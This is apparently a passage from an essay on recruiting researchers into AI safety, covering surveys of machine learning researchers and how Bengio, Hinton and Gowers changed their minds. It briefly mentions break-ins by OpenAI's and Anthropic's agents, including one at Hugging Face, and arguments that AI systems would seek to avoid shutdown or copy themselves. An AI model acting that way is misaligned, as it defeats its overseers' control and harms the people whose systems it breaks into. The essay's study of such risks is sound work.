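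Another of Aaronson's problems has a clearer connection to extinction. Some neural networks never give a certain bad output, even though a random network almost surely would for some input. Christiano asked, roughly, whether there must always be a short reason for this that someone could check. If so, people might be able to confirm, without trying every possible input, that a model will never do something catastrophic. Aaronson doubts that the answer is yes. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out for which kinds of random network the question makes sense, but they haven't answered it.

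Suppose an interesting problem recruits thirty scientists, six of whom end up doing work that bears on extinction, while a moral appeal recruits ten, eight of whom do. The moral appeal has then produced more useful researchers despite recruiting fewer people. Nobody has measured these proportions, and the moral recruits' advantage could easily be smaller, because being convinced of the danger doesn't tell you which research would reduce it. The institute Yudkowsky founded was convinced of the danger and still mostly gave up on its technical agenda.

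Conviction does help a recruit notice when a problem is no longer relevant to safety. Researchers often have to simplify a question before they can prove anything about it, and those who know why the answer matters can tell when they have simplified too much. Haddad could prove a fine theorem about small models that imitate large ones, but rely on assumptions that exclude every dangerous case. She is more likely to avoid this if the safety researcher has explained which cases worry him.

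Interest in research problems can also lead a scientist to the wrong employer. A scientist who comes only for interesting problems has no particular reason to prefer the ones about safety, because improving a model's abilities offers hard problems too, usually with more money and faster results. Colbourn listed speeding up such work among the main risks of his own fellowship. The mathematician who started the 2026 discussion was alarmed that leading colleagues were going to OpenAI without having considered extinction for even five minutes.

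### Whether leaving out the reason deceives

Soares's complaint about advocates who talk to politicians about lesser harms applies equally to a recruiter who fears extinction but talks only about puzzles. Whether omitting that fear deceives anyone depends largely on what the scientist already knows. Leike didn't need to tell Aaronson that some people expect AI to kill everyone, since Aaronson had been hearing it for more than fifteen years. A notice about a government fund for alignment also makes its general purpose plain. But some of the mathematicians now considering jobs at AI companies have apparently never heard the basic arguments, so a recruiter can't assume the reason for the work is obvious to them.

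Some safety advocates have defended starting researchers on material that barely mentions extinction and fits what they already believe, in the hope that they will be more open to the rest in a few months. One critic found this frightening because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion. A defender replied that he would be happy for sceptics to use it on him, and that suggesting a topic leaves people freer than pushing a conclusion does. That is a fair defence of teaching the easier material first, as lecturers do, but it doesn't justify a recruiter who would deny where the argument was heading if Haddad asked.

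A recruiter can also hide motives that have nothing to do with extinction. Aaronson suggested that OpenAI might be hiring him so it could point to a famous scientist working on the problem. He couldn't rule that out, but he had been impressed by how openly and in how much detail its staff discussed the research. An employer that offers a good problem may still not use the solution, as he found when OpenAI shelved the watermark.

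The sender can test whether leaving out his fears is misleading by asking whether Haddad would have decided differently had she known about them. If she would have studied small models anyway, she may be only mildly surprised to learn of them later. If she gave up a grant for what she thought was a project on efficiency, and would have refused to join a campaign against extinction, he has misled her even if every sentence he wrote was true. He can easily avoid this by presenting the question about small models first and then writing: "I care about this because I think AI may kill everyone. You can find the question worth answering without agreeing with me about that."

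## What machine learning researchers say persuades them

Advocates of recruiting through research assume that scientists respond better to good problems than to talk of duty. Since 2022 several people have asked machine learning researchers questions that bear on this, but none of their studies randomly assigned a moral appeal, for example by telling half of the researchers that they ought to work on AI safety, giving the other half an interesting problem, and comparing what the two halves did next. The studies show what researchers like to read, what they believe and what they say would interest them, but not whether the email to Professor Haddad would have done better without the claim of duty.

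People are also unreliable judges of what persuades them. In an experiment psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they chose it for its quality. Scientists may be especially tempted to say that evidence persuaded them, since their profession expects them to follow it.

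### An hour's conversation

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Ninety-two had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five were informally recommended experts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released the first eleven conversations, reports that each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and that Gates laid out reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI. Gates was an outsider to the field whose doctorate, according to Stanford University's *Vael Gates*, is in neuroscience.

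Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were divided on both. Many of those who disagreed thought developers would catch the problems in testing, or that ordinary progress in AI would solve them.

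Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested mostly said it wasn't their problem to address, because they had other priorities and skills. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Scott Aaronson set similar conditions before he joined OpenAI.

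Thirteen out of 55 is 24%, but the true share was probably lower. Gates was less likely to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive, because the question would have frustrated them. If none of the 42 researchers Gates didn't ask was interested, the share falls to 13%. Gates also recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied to the invitation, and thought those who did were disproportionately friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the fee. But the invitation didn't mention AI safety, which made it less likely that only people already worried about the subject would reply.

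Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about a dozen people) said they had done something new at work because of it. None of that dozen had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Researchers' stated interest in a new field may be a poor guide to what they later do, though a dozen people are too few to be sure.

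These figures are hard to interpret, though they are impressive for a single conversation with a stranger. Gates didn't ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who decided the arguments were weak could also have reported a lasting effect. There was no comparison group, and the evidence was changing quickly. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, one of the systems that changed Aaronson's view. Some people may also have given a generous answer to an interviewer they liked. And since Gates stated the stakes and asked questions, we can learn little from the interviews about how the same people would have reacted to being told they had a duty.

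Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held similar conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke one-on-one with 311 experienced machine learning professionals. Its staff described the risk of extinction and other catastrophes from AI, suggested research directions close to the person's own expertise, and told them about jobs and funding. Of the 52% who gave feedback right after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Those who gave no feedback may have been less impressed. The acceleration could also be modest. In an earlier appeal for donations, Arkose said it would count getting a professor involved one to three months sooner as a great outcome.

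Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Funders gave little or no explanation, but Arkose's staff guessed that some might have feared poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety. Arkose's figures can't show whether that fear was justified, because they include only people who agreed to a call.

A group like Arkose could have tested part of this with little extra effort. It wrote to between 200 and 500 researchers a week, and 2.3% responded. To be reasonably sure of detecting an increase to 3.5% from adding a claim of duty, it would have had to send each version of the email to about 3,000 people, which would have taken between 12 and 30 weeks. Gates said they had never compared versions of the 2022 invitation, and Arkose reported no such test when it closed. Even a clear result would have shown only which email got more replies, not whether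 more researchers changed field.

### Texts that researchers like

In late 2022, Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns published a small pilot study of which introductions to AI safety suit this audience. About 28 authors, picked at random from the major conferences, read or watched eight pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

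Researchers clearly preferred a set of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University, came next. Pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano ranked in the middle. An essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on why alignment could be hard ranked lower, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last.

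In their comments, the researchers often said they disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fears. They wanted empirical evidence, realism and to hear from other AI researchers. This seems to support recruiting through research. Two authors popular with people who already worry about AI came last with these researchers.

But readers rated moral appeals more favourably than their comments would suggest. Bowman's "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" was among the best-liked pieces, and its title comes closest of the eight to a claim of duty. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of software that handles human language.) Readers who said they disliked philosophy gave their highest ratings to Steinhardt's posts, which defend it by arguing that machine learning researchers should take thought experiments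 more seriously. Bowman and Steinhardt were both respected machine learning researchers writing for their peers. Readers may accept a "should" or a thought experiment from a colleague that they wouldn't accept from a philosopher, but the study can't separate the effect of the author from that of the argument.

The ranking calls for care for other reasons too. Everyone read the same eight pieces in the same order, which might have affected how strange a talk about extinction seemed. Gates, who was running the study, wrote one of the best-rated pieces. And Gates and Burns didn't measure what the researchers believed before and after each piece. A reader can enjoy an essay because it doesn't challenge her opinions, or dislike a talk that goes on bothering her for weeks. One commenter on the results noted that the two least popular pieces were probably also the most direct about extinction. The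 commenter thought gentler introductions might persuade more people, but might also lead them to work on topics that matter less for survival.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field did measure beliefs before and after reading, and assigned the readings at random. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Each read one of four short passages. One was from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used. Another was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The third was from an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies, and the fourth was from a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement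 with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages changed people's beliefs by a statistically significant amount. This is the best illustration so far that people can rate a text highly without being persuaded by it. But it doesn't show that vivid writing has no effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and a shift that large after five minutes' reading would be remarkable. As Field describes them, none of the passages asked readers to change what they worked on, so even this experiment didn't test an appeal to duty.

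In the written comments, one reader complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another complained that the author had naively extended a line on a graph. Both were objecting to the quality of the reasoning, and they may or may not also have minded being frightened.

### From agreement to action

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, while he was a student in Tübingen. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he reports that they were more open to the subject than he had expected but that most of them really disliked alarmism. When he began with extinction, people were less likely to take him seriously. Some suspected a version of Pascal's mugging, and others thought he wanted attention. Hobbhahn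 found this understandable. He is sceptical himself when someone says that fertilizer will wipe out humanity, because he can't think of how it could.

He had more success with technical problems, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network does what it does. He also asked people to imagine a system ten years more advanced than GPT-3 that nobody understood or could control. That alone often led them to say someone should work on the problem. He usually didn't mention extinction unless they asked.

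Hobbhahn's experience partly conflicts with the other studies. He found that detailed arguments like Cotra's usually worked well in conversation, whereas the researchers in the pilot study rated her essay near the bottom. Perhaps such arguments work better when listeners can interrupt. He also found professors the most dismissive, but in Gates's interviews age made little difference, and the researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have more influential publications. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, as a student, and warned readers not to make much of this. One commenter, who had talked to 30 to 50 academics, said that those on the left responded more to arguments about bias and unemployment, while conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction.

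Hobbhahn's most important finding for recruiters is that even people who agreed that AI safety was a really big problem, and knew they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". They had practical reasons. A doctoral student has to publish, and in 2022 many academics didn't consider safety a serious field. He concluded that telling such a person to drop their work and switch to alignment was unreasonable from their position. It helped most to show them how to move into safety from their current topic, and to reassure them that they could combine it with an academic career. He later spoke to lawmakers, journalists and campaigners, who were much more receptive, but he guessed that even among them fewer than one in ten did anything substantially different.

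This is a problem for every method of recruitment, including his own. Haddad has grants to honour and students to supervise, whether she finds a safety problem fascinating or accepts a duty to work on it. Many of the academics who wanted to help were more interested in redescribing their current research as safety than in changing it, and Hobbhahn admitted he had done this himself. A recruiter who counts the people who say they now work on safety would include everyone who had only redescribed their research.

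Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some people thought the subject mattered. He compared being targeted for persuasion to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, much as Naomi Saphra compared safety recruiters to religious ones. When he thought of his belief as a working hypothesis, he became more willing to take criticism, and he felt the conversations went better. This is close to what critics of moral pressure mean by epistemic respect. His evidence that the approach works is weaker than his evidence that it is more pleasant, because he didn't track who heard which version, and over the same years he gained seniority and practice while AI became more impressive. He does know of people who went into AI safety because of conversations with him.

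### What researchers say in newer surveys

Most of this evidence dates from 2022, and some of the objections researchers raised then are less convincing now. Among the 22% of Gates's interviewees who thought humanity would never develop human-level AI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. That objection is harder to make after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Researchers who wanted examples of dangerous behaviour in existing systems can now consider the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

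*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, as a natural consequence of this automation. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many of them had published on the subject, attended workshops about it or knew someone connected with the study, so the interviews don't measure how far the profession has moved since 2022. But they do show that a recruiter can now find senior researchers who will discuss such scenarios seriously.

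The larger surveys are older but include people with less interest in the subject. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. But as Hobbhahn found, agreeing that someone should do more of this research is much easier than doing it. Some participants also resented the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, which Hobbhahn's listeners had also wanted.

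Two surveys asked about responsibility, which is closer to a claim of duty. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of AI researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world, more than the survey team had expected. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

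So most researchers are familiar with the idea that their work carries moral responsibilities, and a recruiter who mentions it won't necessarily offend them. But these answers don't commit anyone to much. Haddad could agree that the creators of AI systems are responsible for them and assume that "creators" means the companies, since she only makes training cheaper. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most about AI, almost a quarter of the answers were about how other people use it, for example maliciously or without thinking. And "should be concerned" is a much weaker claim than "should move your group onto alignment". In Field's survey 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They apparently think researchers should worry about these risks, but less than they are told to.

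### Whether sceptics have simply not heard the arguments

Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of survey respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew AI safety concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

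If Field is right, recruiters should mostly teach rather than make moral appeals, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought others overstated catastrophic risks. It is also unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads to familiarity. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included professional safety researchers, who know these terms because of their job. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those who find the subject silly may have been the least likely to respond.

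A survey at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 gives Field some support. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then answered questions and counterarguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, 89 audience members completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

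So a blunt statement of the stakes, from someone nearly certain of doom, can move newcomers who chose to hear it. Haddad is a different case. Few people in the audience were academic researchers, and nobody checked whether the self-described experts were experts. The survey had no comparison group and didn't follow anyone beyond that evening. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. The pattern among the experts may only mean that people who know an argument well have already adjusted their beliefs to it.

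In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. They were discussing how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts.

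According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three gave a reason unrelated to the discussion: policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

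Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to summarize them, and both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive this century. They differed more over how fast the world changes. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said they would take more notice of real demonstrations, such as an AI that copied itself and avoided shutdown. But learning by 2030 whether an evaluator like METR had found such abilities was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

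Most of these sceptics were professional-level forecasters, not machine learning researchers, and neither side was trying to recruit the other. Small changes of mind are also normal in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about a third of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported a clear change in belief, though many came away with a more nuanced view. Still, if 80 hours of careful argument moved the median sceptic by 0.02 percentage points, a recruiter shouldn't expect one email to move Haddad from 1% to 10%.

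A recruiter may not need to convince sceptics of a particular forecast. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone like this might agree to help anyway, and it could be more useful to discuss what there is to do than to argue about the number.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thought this was probably because participants trusted their peers to do so only in response to surprising new information, though some may have wanted to agree with the people around them.

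## How prominent researchers changed their minds

Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate expected to learn something if their own peers changed their minds. Since 2023 some of the best-known researchers in AI and mathematics have changed theirs, and several have described how it happened. Their accounts cover years, and we can compare what they said with what they did next. But the accounts rely on memory, and a scientist has reasons to remember following the evidence and, if hoping to persuade colleagues, to make the change look sensible. Researchers who weighed the same arguments and stayed calm rarely write essays about it, so these cases can show how researchers change their minds but not how often the arguments persuade them.

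### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio knew the argument about four years before he acted on it. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In his 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio recalls that he understood the warning intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him emotionally or for his career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably look quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he kept trying to make neural networks reason.

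When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it handled language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had argued in papers that such systems lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had been working for over two years on a way to supply it. If his approach worked, that gap might close soon. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

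Moral feeling seems to have held Bengio back at first and motivated him later. Accepting the conclusion meant questioning the value of his own work, and he writes that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for comforting arguments. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". The email to Professor Haddad has a similar sentence about blame. Although Bengio had reached the thought largely through his own reading and research, he still needed a winter and much of a spring to adjust to it. Once he believed the danger might be close, thinking of his grandchild, then 20 months old, made the danger hard to put aside.

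Other people's contribution is less clear. At the end of the essay, Bengio thanks fifteen people, including David Krueger, but he describes no conversation with any of them. Yet in his 2026 letter urging researchers to leave frontier AI companies, he says that he played down colleagues' warnings for years. He may not know himself whether those warnings had no effect or made him quicker to see what ChatGPT meant.

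Bengio's accounts also differ in smaller ways. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction when he first encountered ChatGPT, whereas in the essay he starts by looking for its mistakes. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years, which is shorter than "decades to centuries". Journalists also reconstructed parts of the story. A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. These differences make it unwise to rely much on the exact order of events in anyone's story, though they don't suggest dishonesty.

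Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who worries, partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The sceptic objects that nobody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, and Bengio answers that he used to think exactly like this. He also invites experts to estimate the risk for themselves from four probabilities:

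- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). Someone who puts all four at 50% gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Someone who agrees about B, C and D but puts A at 5% gets about 2%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how forecasting a shorter timeline could multiply a person's estimate of the danger by ten without any change in their moral views. Bengio changed his estimate of A because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The exercise also respects readers' judgment more than most appeals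 do, since a reader who gets a low number has still done what Bengio asked.

Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023 asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He went further by testifying before the US Senate and telling TIME that he intended to start moving his research towards technical AI safety. Two years later he founded LawZero.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, had faced something like a moral challenge long before he changed course. Raffi Khatchadourian described it in a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argued for worrying about AI. Hinton told Bostrom he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the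 truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He also remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect machines to reach that point before 2070, and he continued his research.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about when AI would surpass human intelligence, because of a technical argument about how digital systems learn. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one neural network. Each copy reads different documents and works out how the strengths of its connections should change. The copies then pool those changes, so each benefits from what all of them have read. This works because the copies are exactly alike, and an adjustment that helps one helps the rest. Brains differ from one another, so even if Hinton could read out the strength of every connection in his own brain, the numbers would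 be no use to Yoshua Bengio, whose neurons are connected differently.

People have to share knowledge by talking instead. Bengio, who took up the argument after Hinton lectured in Cambridge that May, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits a second. At that speed, reading out a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a good teacher passes on an idea and leaves the pupil to form their own connections. But the gap is so large that Hinton's point holds even after a large correction.

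Hinton had long assumed that the brain learned better than artificial networks and that making AI more like the brain would improve it. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that its learning method might be better than ours. But GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same material. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so.

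None of this shows that such systems would be dangerous. Hinton also needed his claim about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones to reach that conclusion. He had made that claim to Bostrom eight years earlier, and the new argument made the danger seem nearer to him.

Hinton's account of his own responsibility is milder than Bengio's. He told Metz that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. On the day he won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he distinguished guilt over doing something you knew you shouldn't from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second. A critic could ask whether he can claim that, given his conversation with Bostrom. Still, he took the danger very seriously without accepting much blame, so a recruiter can't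 assume that scientists must feel guilty before they act.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and he has mostly warned the public instead of taking up alignment research. His change of mind therefore produced an influential advocate rather than the result Haddad's correspondent wants.

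Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes it less likely that one simply followed the other. But their estimates of the risk weren't independent, since both were reacting to the same few systems and had worked on the same kind of neural network for decades.

### Tim Gowers and a colleague's request

In the autumn of 2026, a colleague's appeal led Tim Gowers, a British mathematician and 1998 Fields medallist, to study extinction risk from AI before he was convinced of it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he had previously preferred to worry about climate change. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI and had thought about it much more than he had.

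In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been looking for a well-known scientist to press him on whether everyone was about to die. The recording was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the danger much less seriously than Yudkowsky and offered only what he calls layer-1 arguments, the ones that occur to people when they first consider a question. He mostly argued that an AI would need to want something before it could want to kill us. The conversation did not lead him to start reading about the subject.

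Part of him was resisting. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that risk. He compares this resistance to his refusal, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it and kept eating meat, with only slight discomfort. Much later he cut down a lot because of the climate, and after that he began to care more about the animals.

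In September 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who was leaving mathematics for AI safety, asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than better theory, but thinks the situation needs everyone who can help. Gowers adds that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% is a guess at what mathematicians could achieve as a group.

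Gowers agreed to join, though he was not as worried as Tsimerman. He said he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and that with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it. He then decided to think harder about it himself. At a conference dinner Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned towards AI safety, gave him Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had been avoiding that too, "for Peter-Singerish reasons". He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

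So the stakes and a colleague's example came first, and the study came afterwards. Tsimerman's appeal differed from Yudkowsky's in ways that might explain why it worked. Tsimerman was a fellow mathematician at the top of the profession who had just changed his own career, and he asked Gowers to join a panel, which Gowers could do without agreeing about the danger. Extinction risk also became a prominent topic in the news while Gowers was drafting his post, and he learned disturbing details of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One case isn't enough to show which of these mattered.

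Gowers now hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to try to convince them of any particular view. He advises an institute and writes about the question, which strictly speaking does not make him a recruit. But he used to avoid the arguments and now examines them in public, which a recruiter would have had trouble getting him to do two months earlier.

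Tsimerman's change seems to have been slower. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a decade of growing concern as neural networks became more powerful, but doesn't name anyone who persuaded him. One possible influence is Andrew Critch, the AI safety researcher with whom he wrote his 2025 paper on ways AI might kill everyone, though he could just as easily have written it because he was already convinced. According to BetaKit, he said in July 2026 that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a company that builds AI. By September he was co-founding the institute, which is unaffiliated with any company and will start its first full research semester in January 2027. He recruits mathematicians by appealing to both the stakes and the interest of the problem. He says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence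 safe, and that mathematicians are extremely comfortable working where they don't know the answers.

### The letter to the Royal Society

Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on 16 September 2026. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern" about how fast AI is developing and what that could mean for humanity. The letter had almost 200 signatories by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and about 500 more mathematicians eventually endorsed the original letter. The signatories wanted the Society to publicly declare the situation an emergency and to use its authority to convey this to the government and the media. They offered no detailed plan for regulating AI and didn't call for a moratorium,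 as Коваленко notes in a Ukrainian summary, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (2026).

The signers started from results in their own field. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research (quoted in Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). They also mentioned an OpenAI model's result related to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow that mathematicians have worked on for about 90 years. If AI can advance this quickly in mathematics, they argued, it may do so in hacking, autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, so nobody should dismiss warnings about those fields as exaggeration.

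They therefore relied on both AI results and other people's warnings. They could vouch only for the results, which they used to argue that the warnings should be believed. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, made this argument explicit when he presented the letter in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often ask whether talk of existential risk is just hype from AI companies. He answered that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is a reason to be very worried.

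To protect that independence, the signers stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept Tao from signing a letter he supported, because he had collaborated with the AI industry. Such a rule can exclude some of the people who know the systems best.

Mathematicians have authority on how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but much less on whether an AI system would acquire dangerous goals or whether skill at proofs carries over to making weapons. Klainerman, for example, accepts the results but not the extinction argument. The letter is good evidence that hundreds of mathematicians found the recent progress alarming, but weaker evidence about how likely extinction is.

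Some of them may also have been alarmed about their profession. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that, in the same month, 25 Fields medallists issued a separate declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and mathematics. A mathematician could reasonably sign both, but people who have just watched a machine do their life's work may find it easier to believe that the machine threatens everything else. Gowers, at least, kept the two concerns apart. He explained on his blog why he had not signed the medallists' declaration, while WebMind's *Математичарите предупредуваат*, a Macedonian news report, lists him among the signers of the letter to Nurse. If the report is right, he signed a statement of extreme concern roughly two weeks before he read the book that helped him organize his thoughts about extinction.

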